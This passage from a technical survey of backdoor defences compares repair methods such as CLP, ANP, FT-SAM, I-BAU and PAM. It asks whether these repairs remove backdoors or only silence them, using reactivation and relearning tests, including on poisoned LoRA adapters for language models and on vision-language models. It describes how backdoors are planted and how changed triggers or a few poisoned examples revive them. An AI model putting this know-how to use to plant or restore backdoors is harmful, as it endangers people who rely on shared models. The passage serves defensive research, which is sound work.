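For example, suppose a layer has 64 channels, of which 32 have a value of 0.9 and 31 have a value of 1.1. The last channel's convolution weights alone give 0.6, but its batch normalisation, with a scale of 1 and a stored standard deviation of 0.2, raises the value to 3.0. The layer's mean is then 1.03 and its standard deviation 0.27, so the cut-off at *u* = 3 is 1.83 and CLP prunes the last channel. Without the merging step, this channel would have looked like the least sensitive in the layer.

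The cut-off fails if too many channels are sensitive. With eight channels at 3.0 and the others split evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, the mean rises to 1.25 and the standard deviation to 0.67. This raises the cut-off to 3.25, so CLP prunes nothing. At most 1/(1 + *u*²) of any set of values can lie *u* standard deviations or more above the mean. CLP therefore can't prune more than 10% of a layer at *u* = 3, or 3.8% at *u* = 5, however sensitive the channels are, and it can completely miss a backdoor that is spread over more of the layer.

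Zheng and colleagues found that the sensitivity bound correlated strongly with TAC in a ResNet-18 backdoored with BadNets. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the mean attack success rate to 2.81% and lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. It took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

The defender still has to choose *u*. Values from 3 to 5 worked against Blend, but the range was narrower for a clean-label attack. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which didn't work on the other architectures. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 in general. A defender with no clean images can't check that recommendation on their own network, because they can't measure how much accuracy it loses at a given *u*.

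CLP also failed against several attacks in a later test on ImageNet. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied it to backdoored ResNet-50 networks in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. CLP reduced the ASR to 0.0% for BadNets and 13.7% for WaNet, but left it at 87.9% for Blend, 87.2% for Reflection and 99.9% for frequency DAR, one of the team's own attacks. They also tested OTBR, which needs no data either and fuses a pruned copy of the network with the backdoored one. It left an ASR above 90% on all eight networks.

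### Images from another source

A defender without images from the original training distribution may be able to generate substitutes or collect them elsewhere. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared such substitutes with images held out from the original data set, using clean sets 5% of the size of the training set. This table gives clean accuracy in per cent after they repaired a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10.

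| Clean set | ANP | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved images | 89.03 | 88.72 | 90.20 | 86.79 |
| Images with changed brightness | 86.91 | 88.23 | 89.72 | 87.58 |
| Synthetic images | 88.44 | 86.19 | 87.82 | 88.50 |
| ImageNet pictures, shrunk to fit | 82.74 | 76.42 | 79.66 | 79.87 |
| The same pictures after calibration | 86.48 | 85.06 | 86.99 | 83.98 |

The ASR was at most 3.23% in every case, so the substitutes affected accuracy much more than backdoor removal. Using synthetic images instead of reserved ones lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and SAU did slightly better with the synthetic images. The shrunken ImageNet pictures lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Accuracy fell much further on Tiny ImageNet, where FT-SAM with synthetic images left a BadNets network only 15.39% accurate.

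Images from the original training set preserved accuracy best, but fine-tuning on them worked poorly against the Blend attack, and unfamiliar images worked better. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored starting point. The network has already learned to classify its training images, so they probably produce only small gradients.

The last row of the table shows the effect of their remedy, guided input calibration. For each substitute image, the defender searches for a small perturbation that makes the backdoored network more confident in the correct label. The search takes 100 steps and can change each pixel value by up to 0.1. The defender then runs the repair on the altered images. On Tiny ImageNet, calibration raised FT-SAM's accuracy from 15.39% to 39.62%.

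Calibration could add something like the trigger to the images, because it relies on the backdoored network. If the target label is "plane", for example, adding such a pattern to a picture of a plane would also raise the network's confidence in that label. Wei and colleagues inspected the altered images and found no sign of this. The attack success rate rose slightly in several tests, which they attribute to calibration bringing the images closer to the original data.

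A defender may also have images but no labels. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the backdoored network's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation. Images without a trigger don't activate the backdoor, so the student has little chance to learn it. The method chooses the student's starting weights layer by layer. It worked against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with negligible loss of accuracy, using unlabelled images from inside and outside the original distribution.

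Lee and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet that distillation removes ordinary backdoors. When they distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18, the attack success rate fell from 99.11% to 0.11% for BadNets and from 99.89% to 0.10% for Blend. However, they trained the student for 100 epochs and also used the correct labels, so their result doesn't show that a few unlabelled images are enough.

### When the clean set helps the backdoor survive

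None of these experiments put triggered images with the attacker's label into the clean set. Wei and colleagues knew which training images were poisoned and kept them out. A real defender who filters a suspect training set may miss some poisoned images. These would counteract a repair like ANP, because removing a backdoor neuron would raise the loss on them.

Lee and colleagues measured a related case, in which unaltered images still help the backdoor survive. In their attack, discover-and-relabel (DAR), the attacker finds a pattern that many training images already nearly match, then changes the labels of the closest 3% to 5% to the target label. The spatial version uses a 4×4 patch in the bottom right corner, and the frequency version uses the image's coarse, low-frequency content. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker copies the pattern into any image.

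Ordinary clean images contain close matches to this trigger, and the backdoored teacher tends to give them the target label. Distillation passes this behaviour to the students, which had an ASR between 94.8% and 99.0% although their training images were unedited. With computer-generated images, the student's accuracy was only about 15%, but its ASR was still at least 94.8%. When Lee and colleagues used a 50-class subset of ImageNet without the target class, the ASR fell to zero.

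Correct labels don't reliably solve the problem either. Fine-tuning on 1% of the data left frequency DAR with an ASR of 99.8% on ResNet-50. On ResNet-18 it lowered the ASR to 3.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 68.2% to 54.7%.

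## Whether repair removes the backdoor or only silences it

A repair has removed a backdoor if it is no easier to induce the backdoor behaviour in the repaired model than in a comparable model that was never backdoored. An attacker can try to do this by changing the input or by training the model a little further. The comparison is needed because even a clean model gives wrong outputs when the input perturbation is large enough, and acquires a backdoor when trained on enough poisoned examples.

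The ASR on the original trigger can't show whether a repair removed the backdoor or only silenced it, because it only measures whether the trigger's effect passes a threshold. Suppose again that the attack succeeds when the trigger adds more than 8 to the target label's score. One repair lowers the addition from 20 to 7, and another lowers it to 0. Both bring the ASR to zero, but only the second leaves no connection for later training to strengthen. In the first network, the attack returns if a changed trigger adds another 1.5 or if training strengthens the remaining connection by a quarter.

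### Comparing the networks' internal responses

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measure what remains inside a repaired network with a backdoor existence coefficient. It uses three networks: the backdoored one (A), the repaired one (D) and a clean one (C). In each layer, they select the neurons of A with a high trigger-activated change (TAC), then record how those neurons respond to triggered images in all three networks. They compare the responses using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical responses. With *S* for this score and *N* for the number of layers, the coefficient is

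(1/*N*) Σₗ [*S*ₗ(D, A) − *S*ₗ(C, A)] / [*S*ₗ(A, A) − *S*ₗ(C, A)].

The backdoored network scores 1 and the clean one 0. If, in one layer, the clean network's similarity to the backdoored network is 0.4 and the repaired network's is 0.85, that layer contributes (0.85 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.75.

Zhu and colleagues plotted the coefficient for six repairs, which did not include ANP. It was relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and notably high for feature shift tuning (FST), which resets the final layers before fine-tuning. For all six, the coefficient stayed well above zero even where the ASR was close to zero.

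A high coefficient is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than it seems. A repaired network starts from the backdoored weights, while the clean network comes from a separate training run, so some of the repaired network's similarity to the backdoored one probably comes from those starting weights. The coefficient also measures whether neurons still respond to the trigger, not whether their response affects the output. FST's high value may mean only that resetting the final layers disconnected these neurons from the output but left them in place. A network repaired with the true trigger would be a useful second reference. Still, Zhu and colleagues found that, for most attacks, the backdoor was easier to reactivate after repairs with higher coefficients.

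### Small changes to the true trigger

For the reactivation test, Zhu and colleagues looked for one change to the attacker's trigger that would make it work again on the repaired network. The change could alter each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They searched both with full access to the network's weights and with access only to its output scores. The table gives mean ASRs in per cent over seven attacks on a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

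| Network | True trigger | Changed trigger, full access | Changed trigger, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 |
| Attention distillation | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| Clean network | – | 85.00 | 56.98 |

Most of the rise from 2% or 4% to over 90% isn't specific to the backdoor. In the last row, a network that never had a backdoor gave the target label to 85% of images under the same kind of attack, because a perturbation of this size can often force a chosen label on its own. The repaired networks averaged 93.92%, about nine points more. When the attack had access only to scores, the difference was three points, and SAU's networks were harder to fool than the clean one.

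The gap between repaired and clean networks was wider in other tests. When the attacker had full access, the changed trigger succeeded on 71.04% of images with repaired Tiny ImageNet networks and 39.76% with clean ones. The rates were 67.14% and 53.33% on GTSRB, and 85.15% and 68.80% for a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. These differences support the conclusion that repaired networks are more vulnerable than clean ones, but by much less than the comparison with the original trigger suggests.

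I-BAU's average matches the clean network's, but only because of the input-aware attack, where the changed trigger reached 21.78%. Over the other six attacks, it averaged 95.27%. The paper gives the same seven numbers for FT-SAM in a different test, so one of the two columns is probably a copying error.

Neural Cleanse left the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged on four of the seven attacks, so there was nothing to reactivate. On the three attacks it did repair, the changed trigger had an average ASR of 94.69%.

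Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, had the same difficulty with a related attack that adds a separate perturbation to each triggered image. Their first version also fooled clean networks. They then used a network repaired with the true trigger as a stand-in for a clean one, and penalised perturbations that fooled it. The revised attack raised the ASR on repaired networks by an average of 66 points, with little effect on clean networks or on images without the trigger.

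This is better evidence of a remnant than a perturbation that fools every network. But the search was designed to find differences between networks, and any two networks differ somewhere. Running the search on a second clean network, with the same penalty, would show how much of the 66 points depends on a backdoor.

### Relearning from a few poisoned images

In their main test, Min and colleagues briefly trained the repaired network on mostly clean images with a few poisoned ones mixed in. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 images for five epochs. Depending on the attack, the poisoned images were five with the BadNets trigger, one with Blend, ten with SSBA, or two with a clean-label trigger. As a control, they gave a never-poisoned network the same training. For a second control, they repaired the backdoored network by trigger unlearning, adding the true trigger to a tenth of the clean images.

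The table gives ASRs in per cent for a ResNet-18 with 5% of its original training data poisoned. BTI-DBF unlearns a reconstructed trigger.

| Network | Mean before | BadNets after | Blend after | SSBA after | Clean-label after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.72 | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 2.73 |
| Repaired with true trigger | 1.34 | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 | 2.22 |
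| ANP | 1.48 | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 | 83.90 |
| FT-SAM | 3.02 | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 | 87.26 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.55 | 100 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 | 92.09 |
| FST | 0.66 | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 | 93.94 |
| I-BAU | 2.88 | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 | 98.32 |

Relearning on five images completely restored the BadNets backdoor in every network repaired without the true trigger, while the never-poisoned control network ended with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.20%. The ASR before relearning did not predict the ASR afterward. FST started with the lowest ASR, slightly below the clean network's, but ended at 94%.

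Pruning did not prevent relearning either. Later training can change the weights that ANP set to zero, and the neurons it keeps may carry part of the backdoor. ANP passed in one case, Blend with 1% of the data poisoned, where its ASR rose only from 0.29% to 0.82% while the never-poisoned network's rose to 2.77%. At the same poisoning rate, the ASR of BadNets returned to 87.11%.

Min and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images small because more, such as ten BadNets images, would significantly raise the attack success rate (ASR) of a clean network too. The test works only when there are enough images for a repaired network to relearn the backdoor but too few for a clean network to learn it. Without a clean network as a control, a relearning result may fall outside that range and so provide no evidence about the repair.

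Fast relearning also has more than one possible cause. The repaired network may keep a weakened connection from the trigger to the target label. Or it may keep only the neurons that detect the trigger, and the new training may quickly connect them to the label. In the second case the backdoor is gone, although the network is still easier to poison than a clean one. Retraining toward a different label would help tell the two apart. If the network learned "frog" as quickly as the original "plane", that would point to leftover trigger detectors. Min and colleagues trained toward the original target, so fast relearning in their tests could have either cause.

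The true-trigger repair is also hard to interpret. It trained the network to give correct answers when the trigger is present, which may have taught the network to actively resist that trigger as well as removing the route from the trigger to the target label. On Blend, the repaired network ended below the never-poisoned network. Abad and colleagues' perturbation search also reached the target label after this kind of repair, though the search had no clean-network control.

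### The path back to the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues explain relearning by where each repair leaves the weights. They take the backdoored weights *W*₀ and the repaired weights *W*₁ and test the networks on the straight line between them:

*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*W*₀ + *tW*₁.

Here *t* is the weight on the repaired network, so the network is fully repaired at *t* = 1 and fully backdoored at *t* = 0. As *t* fell below 0.5, the ASR of most repairs tended to climb above 20%. The true-trigger repair still had an ASR of at most 2% at that point, and its backdoor stayed largely inactive until *t* fell below 0.2. Clean accuracy barely changed as *t* varied.

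They also traced a straight line in weight space from each ordinary repaired network to the one repaired with the true trigger, and found a low ASR along the whole line. On their account, all the repaired networks lie in the same region of low ASR, but most are near its edge, where training on a few poisoned images is enough to push the weights back out. The network repaired with the true trigger lies further inside the region, and its backdoor is harder to restore.

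One weakness is that *t* is a fraction of each repair's own movement, so the curves don't compare absolute distances. At the same *t*, a repair that moved the weights twice as far would have twice the distance to retrace. A method that deliberately moves the weights further gives better support for the account.

### Path-Aware Minimization

That method is Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). It trains on clean images and on images carrying BTI-DBF's reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. At each step it takes the current weights *W*, moves a distance ρ back toward the backdoored network, and computes the gradient there:

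*W*′ = *W* + ρ(*W*₀ − *W*)/‖*W*₀ − *W*‖₂.

It then applies that gradient to *W*. The printed algorithm starts at *W* = *W*₀, where the direction is undefined, so the first step has to be an ordinary one.

A network with one weight, *w*, shows the effect. The backdoored weight is *w* = 0, and the loss on triggered images is max(0, 1 − *w*). Ordinary training stops at *w* = 1, where the loss first reaches zero. With ρ = 0.5, PAM measures the loss at *w* − 0.5, so it continues until *w* = 1.5, which is 0.5 past that point.

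In the experiment from the table above, PAM's mean ASR was 2.24% before relearning and 4.55% after it, compared with 92.09% after relearning for BTI-DBF alone. An imperfect reconstructed trigger can therefore support a much more durable repair if the training moves the weights far enough. Combining BTI-DBF with FT-SAM's training, which guards against small weight changes in any harmful direction, left a mean ASR of 96.53% after relearning, so the direction toward the backdoored network seems to matter. PAM reduced clean accuracy from 94.57% in the backdoored networks to 92.68%.

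After relearning, PAM's attack success rate (ASR) is close to that of the clean control, but not always as low. On the ResNet-18, it was 3.90% for BadNets and 8.31% for the clean-label attack, compared with 0.20% and 1.33% for the never-poisoned network. On a ResNet-50, the ASR for SSBA returned to 14.23%, compared with 3.03% for the control. The paper reports an average ASR below 4.5% on all three data sets, but its table lists 7.48% for Tiny ImageNet.

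A defender also has to choose ρ. The table gives Min and colleagues' results for Blend, in per cent.

| ρ | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR before relearning | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The paper's main CIFAR-10 experiments used ρ = 0.5 for Blend and SSBA and ρ = 0.9 for the other two attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way. The paper suggests raising ρ as long as clean accuracy stays above a chosen limit, such as 92%. This rule needs only clean images and would select 0.7 here.

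### Relearning in language models

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) applies a relearning test to the LoRA adapters that people share to customise language models. The main experiments use a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an adapter that makes it output a malicious command when a trigger phrase is present. The repair removes from each adapted module the direction in which the trigger changes the adapter's output most. This lowered the ASR to 0%.

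They then merged the repaired adapter into the model, attached a new one and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table gives the ASR in per cent on 12 prompts, so each prompt accounts for 8.3 points.

| Starting point | Before | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Loss in epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.399 |
| Six directions removed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.981 |
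| Base model, never poisoned | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.270 |
| Benign adapter, never poisoned | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 100 | 3.020 |

In the first epoch, the repaired adapter went from 0% to 100% while both never-poisoned controls stayed at 0%. By the third epoch, every model in the table had the backdoor, so the first epoch is more informative. An experimenter who trained for three epochs without the controls could have concluded that no repair works, or that the clean model had a hidden backdoor.

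The return depended on how much of the trigger's internal effect the repair had left. Removing directions one after another, from both the input and the output side of the adapter, gave these results:

| Trigger response remaining (%) | 58.3 | 36.6 | 28.4 | 22.7 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR after one epoch (%) | 100 | 100 | 75.0 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 0 |

The ASR before relearning did not reveal these differences. Fu and Gao also ruled out the overall size of the adapter's weights as the explanation. Adding random noise to the poisoned adapter more than doubled its size, but the ASR after relearning was still 100%. Scrambling the adapter's directions while keeping its size reduced the ASR after one epoch of relearning to 0%.

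Whether the six-direction repair counts as removing the backdoor depends on which model it is compared with. The repaired model relearns the backdoor about as fast as the base model learns it, so it passes by that standard. It fails when compared with a benign adapter, which resisted the backdoor better in the second epoch, apparently because its ordinary training pushes against the malicious answer. A user who wanted a working adapter would reasonably choose that comparison. The repair also failed on InternLM2.5-1.8B, where the backdoor returned fully after one epoch.

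To close this gap, Fu and Gao replaced the six directions with parts of a benign reference adapter. This lowered the second-epoch ASR to 25.0% on the 12 prompts and to 43.3% in a larger test of 50 prompts, where the benign adapter scored 42.0%. The added resistance comes from new benign content, so this method does more than delete the backdoor.

In a test of a modified version of Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), the attack success rate returned to 100% after one epoch of training. This version prunes the adapter channels most sensitive to the trigger, whereas the original works without access to the trigger, so the result is only indirect evidence about the original method.

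### Relearning in vision-language models

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tested models that describe images or answer questions about them. Their repair, OrthoPurify, briefly fine-tunes the original pretrained weights on 64 clean examples to find the directions in which normal training would move them. It then takes the main directions in which the suspect model's weights have changed and removes those that differ most from the normal ones. Across six attacks, two models and two tasks, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%.

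In one experiment, repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B were trained on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. In models repaired with fine-pruning or CLP, the backdoor returned to a high attack success rate after training on as few as 50 examples. It returned much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify. But the experiment did not include a never-poisoned model for comparison, and the original attacks had used about 300 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a clean model. Training on the larger sets could therefore poison a clean model too.

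CLP's result is also weak evidence that a removed backdoor can return, because CLP had not removed the backdoors to begin with. Before any poisoned training in the relearning test, ASR after CLP was still 59.77% on BadNets and 50.59% on TrojVLM, the two attacks tested. Fine-pruning had lowered ASR to 0.59% and 3.71%, so its result is more informative. Yang and colleagues did not include ANP in the relearning test. In the same captioning setting, ASR on BadNets was 74.20% after ANP.

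A measurement of the weights fits the relearning results. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the weight change along the directions they attribute to the backdoor survived each repair. At most 17% survived OrthoPurify, which is expected because OrthoPurify removes these directions by design. At least 93% survived the other methods. One of these was fine-pruning, where the BadNets ASR was below 1%, so the attack had stopped working while nearly all of this part of the weight change remained.

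### What the attacker needs

An attacker who can retrain the repaired model can do more than one who can only send it inputs, and could often plant a new backdoor anyway. On CIFAR-10, five poisoned BadNets images restored the old backdoor and ten began to plant one in a clean network, so this attacker would need only a few more images if the old backdoor were completely gone. The relearning test is therefore more useful for measuring what the repair left in the weights than for assessing this threat.

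Relearning can still matter when the owner does the retraining. Dunnett and colleagues cite a survey in which 48.1% of respondents relied on third-party models, typically fine-tuning them for their own use. If a few poisoned examples get into the fine-tuning data, a repaired model may recover its backdoor, even though a clean model would not acquire one from the same data.

An attacker can change the trigger without access to the repaired model's weights. The attacker who planted the backdoor knows the trigger and may have kept a copy of the backdoored network. Zhu and colleagues simulated such an attacker by fitting the change to copies repaired with other methods. The changed trigger then succeeded on 80.55% of images against SAU and 70.33% against FST. A defender could add random noise to every input, but noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value lowered clean accuracy to between 67% and 70%,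 and the changed trigger still worked on 57% to 75% of images.

### How the methods rank

The next table shows the mean ASRs on CIFAR-10 from both tests. The tests used slightly different networks and attacks, so each column is best compared with its own clean control.

| Network | Changed trigger, full access | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 85.0 | 2.7 |
| Repaired with true trigger | not tested | 2.2 |
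| PAM | not tested | 4.6 |
| ANP | not tested | 83.9 |
| FT-SAM | 96.0 | 87.3 |
| BTI-DBF | not tested | 92.1 |
| FST | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| I-BAU | 84.8 | 98.3 |
| SAU | 91.5 | not tested |
| Attention distillation | 97.2 | not tested |
| Neural Cleanse | 97.6 | not tested |

PAM ranks first among the methods a real defender could use because it is the only one of them with a relearning result close to the clean control's. Its weak point is that it has not been tested with a changed trigger.

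ANP, FT-SAM, BTI-DBF, FST and I-BAU all fail the relearning test, and their ranking changes with the network. I-BAU has the worst mean on ResNet-18, but on ResNet-50 its mean is 58.3%, compared with 83.8% for ANP and 57.3% for FT-SAM. I-BAU also has the best result against changed triggers, though there is doubt about its figures.

SAU is harder to classify as removal or silencing. It had a relatively low backdoor existence coefficient and the lowest ASR when the attacker saw only output scores, which makes it the most promising candidate for a relearning test. Attention distillation and Neural Cleanse are less promising because they often left the original trigger working.

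Neither team tested RNP, the weight-change method, BAN, AWM, the latent-change repair or IMS. IMS restores correct labels better than SAU and FT-SAM when little clean data is available, but that doesn't show that its repairs would last.

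## How the methods compare when tested together

Most of the figures so far come from papers that introduce a repair method and use older ones as baselines. Two broader tests, both from 2025, compare many methods under one set of conditions.

### Nine repairs against twelve attacks

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas ran four pruning and five fine-tuning repairs against twelve earlier attacks. Their aim was to test the attacks, so they had no obvious reason to favour one repair over another. They used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, usually with 5% of the training data poisoned, and left almost every repair at its default settings. Most repairs used 500 clean images. Fine-pruning and BTI-DBF, which unlearns a reconstructed trigger, used 2,500, and CLP needs none.

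The table gives the ASR that remains after repair, in per cent, for five repairs and five attacks, with clean accuracy in parentheses. Adap-blend is the Adaptive-Blend attack, which keeps triggered images from forming their own cluster inside the network. The attacker leaves the correct label on some triggered training images and uses a stronger trigger in the attack than in training.

| Attack | No repair | ANP | RNP | CLP | I-BAU | BTI-DBF |
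|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 (93.1) | 1.06 (91.6) | 13.82 (84.0) | 49.02 (89.0) | 76.02 (92.6) | 13.12 (91.3) |
| Blend | 100 (94.4) | 0.33 (93.6) | 57.98 (94.6) | 0.54 (90.3) | 8.84 (91.8) | 100 (91.9) |
| WaNet | 99.37 (93.6) | 0.49 (91.1) | 3.17 (92.9) | 2.12 (91.5) | 0.81 (88.0) | 4.89 (90.3) |
| Narcissus | 99.64 (93.6) | 49.18 (89.8) | 94.59 (91.1) | 97.82 (93.2) | 51.74 (91.5) | 98.11 (90.9) |
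| Adap-blend | 99.67 (92.7) | 67.73 (86.5) | 1.56 (78.6) | 99.62 (92.5) | 37.31 (85.4) | 7.09 (89.2) |

No repair in the table works against all five attacks. ANP nearly eliminates the first three backdoors but leaves an ASR of 49.18% on Narcissus and 67.73% on Adap-blend. RNP removes Adap-blend but lowers accuracy by 14 points. Narcissus has the highest ASR when averaged over all nine repairs, probably because its trigger uses features of the target class. Neurons that detect such a trigger are likely to be used for the normal task too.

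BTI-DBF either works fairly well or fails completely. It leaves an attack success rate below 23% on eight of the twelve attacks and at least 98% on the other four, including 100% on Blend. One would expect this split if its search sometimes finds a pattern unrelated to the backdoor. It failed on those four attacks even though it had five times as many clean images as ANP.

FT-SAM is the best repair in the test. Averaged over the twelve attacks, it leaves an ASR of 5.4%, compared with 15.8% for ANP, 22.7% for both RNP and CLP, 28.4% for I-BAU and 38.0% for BTI-DBF. Even FT-SAM leaves more than 22% on Narcissus and Adap-blend. The four pruning methods leave a mean ASR of 29.4% and the five fine-tuning methods leave 29.0%, so Xu and Koffas's own figures don't support their conclusion that fine-tuning is generally more effective than pruning. Without FT-SAM, the fine-tuning mean rises to 35%.

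They also count an attack as defeated once its ASR falls below 60%. By that standard, ANP defeats Narcissus, although the trigger still works on almost half of the images. The new attack they introduce in the same paper stayed effective against all nine repairs.

One of the twelve attacks uses no poisoned data. The attacker edits a few weights by hand to create a path with a single neuron in each layer before the output, which is the most localised backdoor possible. All four pruning methods reduced its attack success rate (ASR) to below 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 10.10%, but I-BAU and BTI-DBF both left it at 100%.

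Rankings from a single test can be unreliable. ANP cut the attack success rate on Blend to 0.33%, one of the best results in the table, but in the earlier BAN experiments, run by a largely overlapping team, it left the rate at 97.24% with the same default settings.

The results also changed on larger images. Xu and Koffas repeated part of the test on 200 classes of ImageNet with a newer convolutional network, InceptionNeXt. WaNet, one of the easiest backdoors to remove on CIFAR-10, kept an ASR of 99.78% after CLP and 47.27% after I-BAU.

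### Six results for I-BAU on BadNets

I-BAU leaves an ASR of 76.02% on BadNets, which is surprising because BadNets is the simplest attack and Zeng and colleagues reported 12.30% when they introduced the method. Wei and colleagues' results in the SAU paper range from 1.21% to 100%, depending on the network and data set. The table lists the conditions, with accuracy and ASR given as percentages.

| Test | Network and data | Training data poisoned | Clean images | Accuracy | Remaining ASR |
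|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Small VGG, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 5,000 | 84.94 → 83.35 | 12.30 |
| Wei and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 2,500 | 91.32 → 89.15 | 1.21 |
| Wei and colleagues | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 2,500 | 89.36 → 87.82 | 25.72 |
| Xu and Koffas | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 500 | 93.13 → 92.60 | 76.02 |
| Wei and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 5,000 | 56.23 → 52.67 | 98.31 |
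| Wei and colleagues | VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 5,000 | 42.26 → 40.10 | 100 |

The way the teams count successes doesn't explain the gap. Zeng and colleagues seem to include target-class images in their count, and without those images their figure would probably be only about 4%.

The poisoning rate is also an unlikely cause, since I-BAU had still worked against a different trigger at a rate of 5%.

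Architecture matters more. The two CIFAR-10 tests by Wei and colleagues differ only in the network, and the ASR is 24 points higher on VGG-19. Their VGG-19 has no batch normalisation, so I-BAU's usual practice of freezing batch-normalisation statistics during the repair doesn't apply. But PreAct-ResNet18 and ResNet-18 are similar, so architecture probably doesn't explain why I-BAU left an ASR of 1.21% in a test on one and 76.02% in a test on the other. Both of those tests used BackdoorBench's default settings for I-BAU.

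The most likely remaining cause is the clean set, which was five times smaller in the test by Xu and Koffas. Chai and Chen had found that I-BAU left a higher BadNets ASR on ResNet-18 with 500 clean images than with 5,000. A smaller set can also shorten the repair, because if the settings fix the number of passes through the data, a fifth of the images means about a fifth of the weight updates. Consistent with this, I-BAU lost only half a point of accuracy on BadNets, less than on any of the other eleven attacks, which suggests that it barely changed the network.

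The stopping rule differed too. The other two teams used preset schedules instead of matching I-BAU's accuracy to that of a competing repair.

The Tiny ImageNet results may be due to the larger number of classes, which leaves only 25 clean images per class. However, Xu and Koffas had only 13 per class on their ImageNet subset, and I-BAU still reduced the BadNets ASR to 26.06%. I-BAU also lowered accuracy by ten points, so the repair that made larger changes to the network again removed more of the backdoor.

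These explanations are uncertain because no two rows of the table differ only in the clean set, and none of the figures includes the spread across repeated runs.

### A benchmark on larger data sets

The second broad test, *SoK* (November 2025), by Abad and colleagues, combined a survey of 183 papers with 2,798 completed runs. The survey found that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, the full set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy.

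Their own runs used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four architectures, five attacks and default settings throughout. The benchmark covers defences from every stage of training, but of the repairs discussed in earlier sections, it scored only I-BAU and neural attention distillation on both ASR and accuracy. The table gives both methods' averages in per cent, including runs on networks with no backdoor.

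| Data set | Training data poisoned | I-BAU: ASR / accuracy | Distillation: ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None | 0.6 / 39.6 | 0.6 / 68.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 24.6 / 39.4 | 32.0 / 65.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 25.9 / 38.6 | 20.5 / 61.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 26.2 / 38.2 | 25.0 / 62.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | None | 0.1 / 1.2 | 50.0 / 0.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 5% | 4.4 / 1.7 | 50.0 / 0.1 |

Clean, unrepaired networks average about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU therefore halves accuracy on CIFAR-100 and makes the network unusable on ImageNet-1K, whether or not it has a backdoor. Distillation lowers the accuracy of clean CIFAR-100 networks by about 12 points. Losses on clean networks matter because a defender who can't tell whether a downloaded model is backdoored may well repair a clean one.

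On CIFAR-100, I-BAU reduced the average ASR by roughly two thirds, from about 74% to about 25%, but it also halved the accuracy. The average was already below 100% before any repair because many of the original backdoors worked poorly.

On ImageNet-1K the ASR is almost meaningless. Distillation leaves an accuracy of 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, and an ASR of 50% even on networks that nobody had attacked. This is probably because the ruined networks give every image the same label, which makes the ASR 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise. Abad and colleagues also scored how consistent each defence's ASR was across data sets. I-BAU was among the best, but they point out that its accuracy on ImageNet-1K was close to zero, so its consistency means little.

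MetaSift was the only defence that combined high accuracy with a low attack success rate on ImageNet-1K. It looks for a clean subset of the data before training, so it can't repair a model that has already been trained.

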